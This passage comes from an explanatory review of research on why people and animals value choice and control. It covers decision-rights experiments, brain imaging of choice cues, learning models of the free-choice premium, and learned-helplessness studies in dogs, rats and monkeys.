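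Grüner and Rohde (2022), in *The Value of Choice*, found that people on average would pay to avoid an extra choice. Their 3,984 participants came from a representative panel of the German population, and 750 of them received real winnings. The main experiment offered three coin-toss lotteries, which paid 9 or 11 euros, 7 or 14 euros, and 5 or 17 euros. One group chose directly from all three. Another group first chose between a single lottery and the other two as a pair, and anyone who took the pair then picked one of them. Both groups could see all the lotteries from the start.

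Twenty-four percent of people took the lottery at the top of the list of three, while 38% took the lottery that stood alone. These percentages should be equal if people care only about what a lottery pays. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person valued the extra step. The average was negative, although about 41% of people valued the step positively. Impatience does not seem to explain the difference between the groups, because the percentages taking the lottery were still 23% and 36% without the fastest quarter of participants.

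Careless answers may explain part of the 14-point gap. A person who picks at random will take the single lottery half the time when the other option is a pair, but only a third of the time from a list of three. If four in ten people picked at random, this would produce about 7 of the 14 points. That many careless answers is possible, since in a version with a fourth lottery, 39% of those who chose from the full list took a lottery that another one matched or beat on both sides of the coin.

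The experiments also differ in who decides if the person does not. In the experiments with projects, shapes and matched lotteries, another person or a computer program decides. In the German survey, people who take the single lottery keep full control, because they have already seen all three lotteries and decided which one to have. They only avoid choosing again. The survey therefore measures whether people like making an additional choice, and someone who dislikes this may still object to a stranger choosing for them.

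This difference does not explain why Munuera and colleagues found a preference for choice, since their forced option also led to a single known image. But their participants made dozens of quick choices between images, for symbols with no fixed cash value, whereas the Germans made one decision about real money and had to weigh risk against reward. The Germans were also older, with an average age of 53 compared with 30. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so we cannot tell which matters most.

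Grüner and Rohde also describe an earlier experiment in which people bid for sets of options and, on average, valued a set less than the best item in it. Only 25% to 30% of people placed a positive value on the larger sets. Many people therefore seem willing to pay a little to stop someone else from deciding for them, but fewer seem willing to pay for more options.

### What are people paying for?

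People might pay this premium because they want to carry out their own decisions, dislike being subject to other people's decisions, or want power over others. Existing questionnaires do little to distinguish these motives. Freundt and colleagues found no link between willingness to pay for choice and scores on standard scales of autonomy, locus of control (how far people think they control their own lives) or self-efficacy (confidence in one's abilities). These scales measure how much control people think they have, which may have little to do with how much they want.

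In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) repeated the project game with 274 principals in France and Japan to separate the motives. One group faced a human agent. A second faced a computer program, so there was nobody to have power over or to be independent of. A third faced a program that decided for a person who had no say but whose pay was at stake. Subtracting one group's premium from another's gives an estimate for each motive.

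Principals valued the right to decide even when they faced only a program, at 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. When another person's pay was also at stake, this value was 5.9 points higher in France and 9.5 lower in Japan. When that person, rather than the program, was the one who would otherwise decide, it was lower by a further 1.1 points in France and 12.1 in Japan. None of these four changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers conclude that people pay to decide because they want to carry out their own decisions, a motive called self-reliance. In the experiment with shapes, people also paid to keep decisions from a program, which fits this conclusion.

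But the researchers attribute to self-reliance whatever amount remains when no other person is involved. If principals tend to ask for too much effort because they misunderstand the game, that error will count as self-reliance too. The groups were also fairly small, with 41 to 58 principals for each version in each country, so the study could have missed a modest wish for power or independence.

Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, reached a different conclusion with an auction. One player bid for the right to make a choice that affected both players' pay. If the bid failed, the other player made the choice. The researchers varied how far the right gave the bidder three things:

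- freedom, where the bidder's own preferences determine the bidder's pay
- power, where the bidder's preferences determine the other player's pay
- protection from interference, where the other player's preferences would otherwise determine the bidder's pay

After allowing for attitudes to risk, the researchers estimated that the right to decide was intrinsically worth about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A dislike of interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of participants, depending on the analysis. The researchers found only weak evidence that people cared about freedom or power.

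The timing of the decision may explain the disagreement. In the project game, principals choose a project and an effort before they learn whether they will keep the right, so losing it wastes a decision they have already made. In the auction, people bid before they choose, so they have no decision to defend. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the wish to carry out a decision already made may crowd out the wish for independence. A dislike of interference cannot explain why people pay to keep a decision from a computer program, so people probably have more than one motive.

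Both experiments found little sign that people pay for power over others. This agrees with an earlier result from Bartling and colleagues, in which the right to decide had a higher intrinsic value to principals when their interests were closely aligned with the agent's. If principals enjoyed imposing their will, they should have valued the right more when the agent wanted something different.

Some people will nevertheless pay for power. Freundt and colleagues cite a 2020 laboratory experiment by Pikulina and Tergiman in which people paid to determine what others received. *Allure of Power* (2025) points out that economists have largely neglected this kind of power, and suggests that it appeals to people partly because they care how much others get. A person might therefore pay to set other people's earnings because they want a fair division rather than because they enjoy being in charge.

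People may also want power over others as a way to gain control over their own lives. In 2016, social psychologists reported nine studies from Europe, the United States and India that distinguished power as influence over others from power as freedom from others' influence. Experiencing power as freedom predicted a desire for more of it, but experiencing it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy, unlike gaining influence over others, also satisfied the desire for power. *Power and Choice* similarly proposes that power and choice can replace each other because both give a sense of personal control, so people who lack one should want more of the other. On this account, people with no wish to dominate anyone may still seek power if they have no other way to control their own lives.

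## Why is the prospect of choosing rewarding?

If people will give up money to choose for themselves, a signal that a choice is coming should appeal to them before they choose or win anything. Researchers have looked for this appeal in brain scans and used models of learning to explain where it might come from.

### Brain responses to a coming choice

Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow a few seconds after nearby brain cells become more active. A contrast is the signal in one condition minus the signal in another.

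*The Inherent Reward of Choice* (Leotti and Delgado, 2011) used this method while people played a simple card game. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether the player or the computer would choose between a yellow and a blue card. Both colours were equally likely to win, so choosing gave players no control over the reward. They still reported liking the choice cue more. The circuits that connect the cortex with the striatum were more active when players expected to choose than when they expected the computer to choose. The difference was clearest in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which also responds when people expect a reward.

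Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning* that this design did not clearly separate the expectation of choosing from the arrival of the reward. They added a gap of 1.5 to 4 seconds between picking a card and seeing the result, and tested a larger group of 122 people with a median age of 62. Each person did 33 choice trials and 33 no-choice trials. The yellow card now won 100 points 80% of the time and the blue card 20% of the time, so players could learn which card was better. On no-choice trials, the computer copied the pick the player had made three trials earlier, to match the rewards to those on choice trials.

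In an analysis limited to the striatum and midbrain, choice cues again produced more activity than no-choice cues, this time in the putamen, the outer part of the striatum. Across the whole brain, the strongest differences were in the cerebellum and in parts of the cortex that respond to noticeable events or help control behaviour. Ninety-three percent of participants preferred the trials in which they chose. None had a history of major mental illness, but those with more symptoms of depression showed a smaller difference in left putamen activity between the two types of cue.

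In the later study, however, the median participant won only about 62% as many points on no-choice trials as on choice trials. A cue that predicts more points should activate the striatum whether or not participants like choosing. The researchers adjusted for the size of this gap in each participant, but the adjustment may not remove an effect that most of the group shared. This objection does not apply to the original game, where the cards gave equal rewards.

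The response to a coming choice also depends on whether people stand to win or lose money. *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses* (Leotti and Delgado, 2014) compared the two cases. When people could win money, they again liked the choice cue more than the no-choice cue and showed more activity in the ventral striatum. When they could lose money, responses to the two cues did not differ on average, although individual differences in liking correlated with differences in the brain response.

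*A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that people did prefer to choose when losses were the only possible outcomes, and that their striatal activity rose before a choice. These findings may be compatible with those of the 2014 study, because when nothing can be won, avoiding a loss is the best available result and may feel like a gain. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* criticizes the 2014 study on related grounds, for giving players no financial goal or other reference point for telling a net loss from a gain.

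Other researchers have varied how much choice people get. In *Value of freedom to choose encoded by the human brain*, Fujiwara, Usui and colleagues (2013) asked people to pick between a sum of money and a "choice option", a number showing how many items they could choose from. *A common mechanism underlying choices influence on preference and memory* (2020) notes that people gave up money to have more choices. Ly and colleagues report that striatal activity tracked the increasing value of the opportunity to choose.

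Larger choice sets also tend to contain better items. Suppose each item is worth a random amount between 0 and 10 euros to a person, with every amount equally likely. The best of n items is then worth 10n/(n + 1) euros on average, which is 5 euros for one item, 6.67 for two and 8 for four. Someone who cares only about the item they get should therefore pay for a larger set. Fujiwara and colleagues recognise both this motive and a liking for freedom itself.

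More options do not always produce more activity in the striatum. In *Choice overload reduces neural signatures of choice set value in dorsal striatum*, people chose from sets of 6, 12 or 24 items. Striatal activity was higher for 12, which people considered about the right number, than for 6 or 24. Adding one clearly superior item raised activity overall. The striatum therefore seems to respond to the value of a set minus the effort of choosing from it.

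Another imaging study, *Corticostriatal Circuits Encode the Subjective Value of Perceived Control* (2019), compares trials that participants could control with trials they could not. These circuits include part of the prefrontal cortex that also responds when animals can control a stressful event. Studies of this kind measure how much each person values control, which is a better test than checking whether a choice cue produces any response. If brain activity rises with the amount a person would pay for control, it is harder to dismiss as general alertness.

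### Does striatal activity mean pleasure?

Striatal activity is weak evidence of pleasure because the striatum is also active in many other situations. Suppose it responded in 80% of experiments with a pleasant event and in 40% of experiments without one. If pleasure and its absence were equally likely beforehand, a response would raise the probability of pleasure only from 50% to 67%.

Researchers divide reward into liking (pleasure), wanting (the motivation to get something) and learning. According to *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making*, most researchers now link dopamine to wanting and learning more than to liking. A choice cue could therefore make a person eager to act without giving any pleasure. The liking ratings in the card games are separate evidence that the cue is pleasant, but people may also rate it highly because they think choosing is good.

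People who see a choice cue also learn that they will soon have to decide. In the study by Romaniuk and colleagues, players pressed a button on every trial and the cards appeared on random sides of the screen, so neither a difference in movement nor a plan to press a particular button can explain the result. But players had to make a decision only after the choice cue, and the striatum helps to make decisions. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026) recorded single neurons in macaques and found that the ventral striatum helps to select actions as well as value options.

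Some of the striatal response to a choice cue may also reflect readiness to work harder, if the cue signals that effort will be worthwhile. In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, participants accepted effortful tasks more often when they could control the outcome. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes how another part of the striatum, the front of the caudate, can respond when people merely believe that their actions affect an outcome. Its activity may therefore signal perceived control rather than how pleasant that control is.

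The 2014 results on losses help to narrow down these explanations. People have to pay attention and decide both when they can win money and when they can lose it, so attention and preparation alone should have produced a response in both cases. On average, the response appeared only for gains. It therefore probably partly reflects value of some kind, although the scans do not show whether that is pleasure or eagerness.

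### Learning more from one's own successes

People could come to value choice cues because they learn more from rewards that follow their own choices. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) propose this in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, describe the experiment:

1. Participants learned the value of six options by repeatedly choosing between pairs of them.
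2. On other trials, they saw pairs from a second set of six options that looked different, and had to take the one marked on the screen.
3. The marked options repeated the participant's own free choices, so each option in the first set had a twin with the same history.
4. Participants then chose between the twins.

A simple learner should value two options equally if they win equally often, but participants preferred the one they had chosen freely. They showed this preference only for the three pairs of options that won more often than they lost.

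This is better evidence than the common finding that people rate an item more highly after choosing it. They might have liked that item slightly more all along and realized it only when they had to choose. The matched histories rule out that explanation.

Cockburn and colleagues account for the preference with a small change to the trial-and-error learning rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × k × (reward received − old estimate)

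The factor k is greater than 1 when a free choice turns out better than expected, and 1 in all other cases. Suppose a reward is worth 1, the learning rate α is 0.1, k is 2 when it applies to a free choice that turns out better than expected, and the free and forced options both start at 0.5. After one reward each, the free option rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6, while the forced option rises to 0.55. If neither is rewarded on the next trial, they fall to 0.54 and 0.495. The learner now values the free option more, although both were rewarded once in two trials.

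The gap remains after long experience. For an option that pays with probability p, the estimate V settles where average increases and decreases balance:

p × k × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × V, so V = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

With k = 2, the value of an option rewarded 80% of the time settles near 0.89 after free choices and 0.80 after forced ones. For an option rewarded 60% of the time, the values are 0.75 and 0.60.

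The simple rule also predicts a bias that Cockburn and colleagues did not find. After free choices, the estimated value of an option rewarded 20% of the time should settle at 0.33 instead of 0.20, yet participants showed no preference for losing options they had chosen freely. People learn to avoid bad options, so these estimates may have had little time to grow. The full model also includes a "go" pathway in the striatum that promotes actions and a "no-go" pathway that holds them back. A better-than-expected outcome after a free choice strengthens the first and weakens the second more than usual.

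The proposed signal for these changes is dopamine from the substantia nigra, a midbrain region. According to Brown University (2014), where the researchers worked, dopamine released after a rewarding choice strengthens connections between the cortex and the striatum and makes the action more likely in future. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that the signal is stronger when the person has chosen freely.

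Niv and colleagues point out that the same equation would fit if people paid more attention to options they had to choose between. This remains a serious alternative explanation. Niv and colleagues also consider random changes in how much a person values an option. People tend to choose an option when they happen to value it highly, which could make later rewards for it count for more. But this should produce a larger bias for low-value options, the opposite of what Cockburn and colleagues found.

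The researchers tested three genes related to dopamine and found that one, DARPP-32, was linked to the preference for freely chosen options. People with one variant showed the strongest preference for freely chosen options that paid 80% of the time, while others showed it most for those that paid 60%. Simulations could reproduce this difference by changing the balance between the "go" and "no-go" pathways. The result connects the preference to learning in the striatum, but Niv and colleagues note that it does not show how free choice strengthens that learning.

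The experiment also did not test whether people wanted to choose again. To explain why a choice cue is appealing, the account must also include the cue acquiring the value of what follows it. If a blue square leads to an option that a person values at 0.89 and an orange square leads to an identical option that the person values at 0.80, the person should come to prefer the blue square. *On the origin of the reward function* describes how a neutral cue can gain a stored value in this way and then act as a reward in later decisions. A learned preference for choice could therefore look much like an intrinsic one.

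Romaniuk and colleagues tried to detect this step with a model in which the choice and no-choice cues gained value from the points that followed. They tested four learning rates and found no overall difference between the cues in how well the model explained brain activity. They suggest that the yellow card may have been too obviously better, or that their model missed the effect of choosing.

Their results after each card was revealed only partly support the idea that people learn more strongly from free choices. The substantia nigra was more active after people's own choices than after the computer's, as the theory would suggest. But the theory also predicts an especially strong response to good results, and the researchers report only one region where choice changed the response to winning or losing. That region, in the right frontal cortex, responded more when a person's own choice failed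 to win.

### Taking the best of two noisy estimates

A preference for choice can also arise even if people learn the same way from free and forced trials. Q-learning, for example, can overestimate the value of free choice because it values a situation by the action with the highest estimated value.

Suppose two free options and one forced option all have a true value of 0.5. The learner's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, independently of the others, so every estimate is right on average. The best free estimate is 0.4 only when both are 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.6 otherwise. Its average is therefore:

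¼ × 0.4 + ¾ × 0.6 = 0.55

The forced option has one estimate, which averages 0.5. The learner overvalues free choice by 0.05, even though it has no liking for choice and gains no real advantage from it.

For two independent estimates with normally distributed errors, the average excess is about 0.56 times the standard deviation of the error. More experience reduces it. If each option gives a reward half the time and the learner averages the results, the excess is about 0.14 after 4 trials and 0.03 after 100. Someone who values choice only because of this error should therefore lose the preference as their estimates improve.

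The results from Munuera and colleagues do not fit this prediction. When every image was rewarded half the time, the preference for free choice started lower and grew during the test. The preference also persisted when rewards were certain, where a learner has no noise to mistake for value and the best free image is worth exactly as much as the forced one. This error may add to people's preference early in learning, but it cannot be the main reason for it.

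### A built-in reward or a learned one?

A built-in reward for choice would add value to choosing, whatever the outcome. Under either learning account, the preference for choice depends on the rewards a person has experienced. Researchers can therefore look for cases where the predictions differ.

Guaranteed rewards provide one such case. Suppose every trial gives a reward of 1, value estimates start at 0, and the learning rates are 0.1 for forced trials and 0.2 for free ones. After 24 trials of each kind, the estimates are 0.92 for the forced image and 0.995 for the free one. After another 16 forced trials, the forced estimate reaches 0.985 and the gap has almost closed. Faster learning only brings the free image's estimate to the same value sooner, whereas a fixed bonus for choosing would keep the free option ahead permanently.

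In the experiment by Munuera and colleagues, the preference for choice stayed steady through at least 48 test trials when rewards were certain, which favours the idea that choice carries a bonus. Very slow learning could also make the preference last that long, but participants chose the rewarded image almost exclusively after about 12 training trials, so they do not seem to have learned that slowly.

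Model fits support the same conclusion. A model that added a bonus to rewards from free choices best described 33 of the 41 people in the first group who preferred free choice on average. It also did better than a model in which people favoured the free option without valuing its results differently. But Munuera and colleagues caution that a bonus and unequal learning rates can produce very similar behaviour, and that telling them apart probably requires specially designed tasks.

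The early preference in the experiment by Munuera and colleagues appeared before participants had ever picked between the free and forced squares, although they had already seen rewards follow both in training. People also prefer choice in one-off questionnaires about imaginary outcomes, where they have nothing to learn during the study. Learning within the experiment therefore doesn't fully explain the preference, but adults may have learned it earlier, over decades in which choosing often brought them what they wanted.

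Bad outcomes are less useful for distinguishing between the accounts. If the bonus applied to every outcome, people should favour losing options they had chosen freely, but Cockburn and colleagues found no such preference. A bonus that applied only to rewards, as in the model of Munuera and colleagues, would have a smaller effect on options that are rarely rewarded. The mixed results for choice cues before losses also fit more than one account, because avoiding an expected loss is better than expected and could strengthen learning too.

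Leotti and colleagues treat the need for control as biological. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions…*, Leotti argues that people would evolve to find choice rewarding because a sense of control encourages them to face challenges. Cockburn and colleagues instead describe the preference as a by-product of a mechanism that makes learning signals more accurate, so natural selection could have favoured the mechanism without favouring the preference itself.

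Brain scans of adults cannot show whether the value of choice is inherited or learned, because a choice cue could activate the striatum in the same way in either case. A stronger test would be to raise animals in conditions where choosing never brought better results than having no choice, and then offer them free and forced options with the same certain reward. The animals should prefer the free option in the first few trials if the preference is inherited, but not if it is learned from the benefits of choosing.

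## What happens to an animal that cannot control what happens to it?

Animals given shocks they cannot stop often behave differently afterwards from animals given the same shocks and able to stop them. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, discovered this by accident in the 1960s. They gave dogs 64 shocks, each with a tone, and later put them in a box where jumping over a barrier ended the shock. Untreated dogs learned to jump within a few trials, but most of the treated dogs never did.

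Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, left out the tone and found the same failure. They also tested two simple explanations for it. A stronger shock in the box did not help the dogs to escape, which suggests that they had not just become used to shock. Dogs paralysed by the drug curare during the first shocks also failed later. These dogs could not have practised any movement while paralysed, so the failure probably did not come from a learned movement, or a habit of lying still, that interfered with jumping.

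### The experiment with three groups of dogs

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, asked whether the cause was the shock itself or the lack of control over it. They compared three groups of eight dogs:

- **Escape group:** Each dog hung in a cloth hammock and received 64 shocks to its hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. It could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. Otherwise the shock stopped after 30 seconds.
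- **Yoked group:** These dogs received the same number of shocks in the same hammock, but their panels did nothing. Each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for that trial, which came to 226 seconds in total, or about 3.5 seconds per shock.
- **Untreated group:** These dogs received no shocks in the hammock.

A day later, every dog had ten trials in the box with the barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and 10 seconds later the floor began to deliver a shock. Jumping the barrier ended the trial, which otherwise lasted 60 seconds.

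| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.6 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.3 | 6 of 8 |
| Untreated | 25.9 seconds | 2.3 | 1 of 8 |

Dogs that had been able to stop the shock did about as well as dogs that had never been shocked. If control had no effect, a difference as large as six helpless dogs versus none would occur less than 1% of the time. When the researchers retested the six helpless dogs a week later, five failed every trial.

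The researchers had dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press the panel, which could have left that group with the better learners. One of the two later escaped normally in the box, and the other was too ill to test. A more serious problem is that yoking did not equalize how well the two groups could predict the end of a shock. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype*, a comparison of two effects of shock on rats, cites evidence from other researchers that unpredictability may cause the later failure to escape.

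### Did the dogs learn that nothing they did mattered?

Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that the shock ended at the same time whatever they did. In their theory, an animal tries to escape because it expects that trying will help. Once it loses this expectation, it stops trying, even in new situations. The researchers called this state learned helplessness. The theory also explained why a helpless dog that happened to jump, and so ended the shock, often went back to accepting shocks on later trials.

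Maier and Seligman (1976) argued in *Learned Helplessness* that an animal can learn that it is helpless only if it keeps track of how often an outcome occurs when it does not act, as well as when it does. Most learning theorists had considered only how often a reward follows an action. Maier and Seligman's theory therefore implied that dogs and rats have some knowledge of cause and effect, at a time when many psychologists thought that animals learned only habits.

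Two further results supported the theory. Seligman and Maier let nine dogs escape shock in the box before giving them inescapable shocks in the hammock. These dogs pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this experience, and they later escaped normally. Another nine dogs first received inescapable shocks in the box and gained no protection. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) found in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* that helpless dogs recovered after the researchers repeatedly forced them to make the movement that ended the shock. Both results make sense if the dogs' problem was an expectation that experience of controlling the shock could prevent or correct.

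Other findings were harder to explain. Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third later escaped normally, while about 5% of untreated dogs failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' experiences before they came to the laboratory explained these exceptions, but they had no records to confirm it. Rats that had received inescapable shock had little trouble pressing a lever once to end a shock, and failed only when they had to press it three times. A rat that expected nothing it did to end the shock should not press even once, unless a single press is so close to a reflex that it needs no expectation.

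The failure to escape also wore off sooner than a learned belief should. Overmier and Seligman's dogs escaped normally if 48 hours passed between the hammock and the box, and in rats the failure lasts only two or three days. The dogs that still failed after a week had received many more shocks in the box by then. Seligman and Maier suggested that the box itself might have come to trigger a temporary emotional state.

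A 2023 review by Baratta, Seligman and Maier, *From helplessness to controllability*, adds that inescapable shock has many effects besides the failure to escape. Rats eat and drink less, sleep badly, fight less and become more fearful. A theory about why animals stop trying to escape does not readily explain these changes.

### The revised theory and the brain circuit behind it

In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that their original theory was backwards. They now held that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that an animal can instead learn that it has control. The experiment with three groups of dogs could not distinguish between the two theories, because both predict that only the yoked dogs will fail. The evidence for the new theory came from rats with electrodes on their tails. One rat in each pair could end each shock by turning a wheel with its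 paws, while its yoked partner had a wheel that did nothing.

Baratta and colleagues describe the proposed circuit in roughly these steps:

1. Shock excites several brain regions that in turn excite the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. About a third of its neurons produce the chemical messenger serotonin.
2. These neurons release serotonin in the amygdala, where it increases fear, and in part of the midbrain, where it suppresses escape. They also release it in the dorsal striatum, which helps an animal to learn which actions work.
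3. After a long series of shocks, the serotonin neurons stay oversensitive for a few days. Even five minutes with a young rat then causes a large release of serotonin.
4. If turning the wheel ends the shock, a loop between the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus registers the connection.
5. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex then excite inhibitory neurons in the raphe, which quieten the serotonin neurons.

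The oversensitivity lasts about as long as helplessness does in rats, so the circuit explains the timing better than a learned belief would. The raphe is unlikely to detect control by itself, because it has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat and does not receive the touch and movement signals it would need.

Control does not seem to work by weakening the signals that excite the raphe. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* tested one source of these signals, the lateral habenula, in male rats. Uncontrollable shock had its usual effects only if the habenula was active, but having control over the shock did not reduce the habenula's input to the raphe.

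Destroying the raphe, or suppressing its serotonin neurons during the shocks, prevents the later failure to escape. A drug that activates these neurons produces the same failure in rats that have received no shock. This last result is hard to explain with the original theory, since these rats had no uncontrollable shock to learn from.

### Silencing and activating the prefrontal cortex

If the prefrontal cortex provides the protection, silencing it should make controllable shock as harmful as uncontrollable shock. *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) describes a 2005 experiment that tested this by temporarily silencing neurons there with the drug muscimol. Treated rats with a working wheel still learned to turn it and ended the shocks as quickly as untreated rats. But their raphe neurons became as active as those of rats without control,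 and they later did just as badly in the escape test.

Silencing the cortex made no difference to the yoked rats. If they had needed this region to learn that they were helpless, silencing it should have helped them.

Researchers then did the reverse, using a drug to activate the cortex while rats received shocks they could not control. The raphe response was much weaker, and the rats later escaped well even though they had never had any control. So the protection comes from activity in this part of the cortex, which control normally produces.

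### Can one experience of control protect an animal later?

The dogs that first learned to escape in the box were later protected from helplessness, an effect called immunization. Amat and colleagues studied how it works in rats. Some rats first received 100 tail shocks they could end, others received the same shocks without control, and others stayed in their cages. A week later, the researchers gave the rats 100 uncontrollable shocks in a different apparatus. The next day, they tested whether the rats could end a shock by crossing a box and coming back.

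Rats with earlier experience of control escaped about as well as rats that had never been shocked. Their raphe neurons also released much less serotonin during the uncontrollable shocks, about as much as they normally release during controllable ones. Amat and colleagues compare this to an illusion of control, because the brain reacts as if the animal could still stop the shock.

The researchers silenced the cortex at different times to find out when its activity was necessary for the protection. Silencing it during either the first session or the uncontrollable shocks a week later removed the protection. Silencing it just after the first session, or just before the final test, had little effect. The drug anisomycin, which blocks the production of new proteins, removed the protection when rats received it before the first session but not before the second. The experience of control therefore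 seems to cause a lasting change in the cortex that protects rats during later stress. But anisomycin has other effects on the brain, so the evidence for this lasting change is weaker than the evidence that the cortex must be active during both sessions.

The same experiment tests the two theories in another way. If uncontrollable shocks teach rats to expect to be helpless, rats that had already received them should have begun the second session with that expectation. But their raphe response was no stronger than that of rats without this experience. They were slightly worse at escaping, but the difference was not reliable.

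The protection also extends to other kinds of stress and can last for months. Baratta and colleagues report that control over shock protected rats against the effects of defeat by another rat a week later, in a room on a different floor. Adolescent rats that had control at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later. Activating the cortex without shock gave no lasting protection, so the animal seems to need the stress and the cortical activity together.

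### Effects of stress that control does not change

Nearly all of these experiments used male rats. Females learn to turn the wheel just as well, but control does not protect them. They seem to turn it mainly out of habit, repeating a movement because it has worked before and not keeping track of what it achieves. During the shocks, dopamine stays high for longer in females' prefrontal cortex than in males', and this may favour habit. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor there, females relied less on the habit system, and control then protected them.

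Blocking a receptor needed for learning in the part of the striatum that tracks the results of actions had the opposite effect in male rats. They still turned the wheel, but doing so no longer protected them. An animal can therefore control a shock successfully without any benefit beyond making it shorter.

Control also leaves some effects of stress unchanged even in males. Whether or not they can control the shocks, rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less. Their stress hormones rise by the same amount and for the same length of time, and many immune responses do not differ. By contrast, the monkeys that could stop a noise with a lever had nearly normal cortisol levels. The experiments used different species and types of stress, and a hundred tail shocks may be too severe for control to affect the hormones.

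### Disputes over the revised theory

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) disputes the view that helplessness is unlearned. It argues that the prefrontal cortex may have received different amounts of input in rats with and without control, which could explain why it was more active in rats with a working wheel. This is a fair criticism of the recordings alone, but the silencing and activation experiments show that the activity matters, whatever causes it.

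The same critique argues that laboratory rats have never had much control over anything, so they have no expectation of control to lose. On this view, real helplessness requires an animal to believe that it has control and then find that it does not. The critique proposes giving animals a long period of escapable stress followed by a long period of inescapable stress. Amat and colleagues used a similar sequence, and their rats became more resistant to stress instead of helpless. A single session may be too short to build a firm expectation of control, though, so a longer version would still be useful.

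Findings about serotonin also conflict. *Spike firing attenuation of serotonin neurons in learned helplessness rats* reports that raphe neurons in helpless rats fired less when stimulated than those in other rats, and that serotonin release was slower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons become oversensitive. But the researchers sorted the rats by how they behaved after inescapable foot shocks and did not include a group that could control the shocks, so the difference may reflect which rats were already vulnerable rather than the effect of lacking control.

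Other researchers still describe passivity as something animals acquire. According to *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health*, animals struggle at first and become passive once it is apparent that they cannot escape. The revised theory, in which passivity follows prolonged stress, also predicts this sequence. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to compare fish that can end the shock with yoked partners that cannot.

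Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still present helplessness as learned, but they propose that people could also learn controllability as a treatment for depression. Helplessness may be partly learned in people even if rats become passive without learning anything. The rat experiments show that passivity doesn't require a belief that effort is useless, but they cannot rule out that a person forms this belief after failing exam after exam.

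### Raising animals with and without control

Shock experiments test control over something unpleasant for an hour or two, but other researchers have given young animals control over pleasant things for weeks or months. In 1973, Joffe and colleagues reported that rats raised with levers that controlled food, water and light moved around more and defecated less in an open arena than yoked rats, which suggests that the rats with control were less afraid.

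An earlier experiment had inconsistent results. Vasiljkovich (1971), in *Emotionality and Intelligence in the Hooded Rat*, raised 12 male rats with levers that delivered food and water, and 12 yoked rats whose levers did nothing. The rats lived this way for 20, 30, 40 or 50 days after weaning. Compared with the yoked rats, those with control were less fearful in the 20-day and 50-day groups, no different in the 30-day group and more fearful in the 40-day group. Vasiljkovich suggested that building noise had affected the 40-day group. But each comparison involved only three rats with control and three without, so chance could easily have produced the whole pattern. Control made no difference to how well the rats solved mazes.

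Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, ran a longer experiment with 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. From the second month of life, two groups could get food, water and treats by operating devices in their cages. Whenever one of these monkeys did so, two yoked groups received the same things, but their own devices did nothing. The fifth group grew up in a standard laboratory cage without the devices or the variety of treats.

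Tests began in the second half of the monkeys' first year. The monkeys with control were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys were, and they explored a playroom more. They also seemed to cope better with separation from their companions, but only when they could actively do something about it.

On most measures, the yoked monkeys were like those from the standard cage. Mineka and colleagues conclude that control helped the monkeys that had it, not that its absence harmed the others. This fits the revised theory, in which control protects and lacking it has no added effect. But the yoked monkeys also got more treats than those in the standard cage, and any benefit from the treats could have cancelled out harm from the lack of control. The monkeys in each group also influenced one another, so the main comparison is closer to two groups against two than to eight monkeys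 against eight.

Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, gave 12 infant rhesus monkeys treats for 12 weeks. Some monkeys earned treats by pressing a lever, while the others received a treat whenever their partners earned one. The monkeys with working levers pressed more, but the two groups did not differ in baseline cortisol. Any benefit of control in early life may therefore appear only when an animal faces something new or frightening.

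### Do these animals want control?

The shock and rearing experiments show that controllability changes how animals respond to stress, but not that animals seek control for its own sake. None of them let an animal choose between having control and receiving the same shocks or food without it. A dog may press a panel only because pressing stops the pain, and an infant monkey may operate a device only because it delivers treats. Female rats turn the wheel as readily as males even though control does not protect the females, so an animal's use of control is poor evidence that it values having it. An animal may also benefit from control without wanting it.

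## How does a brain work out what it controls?

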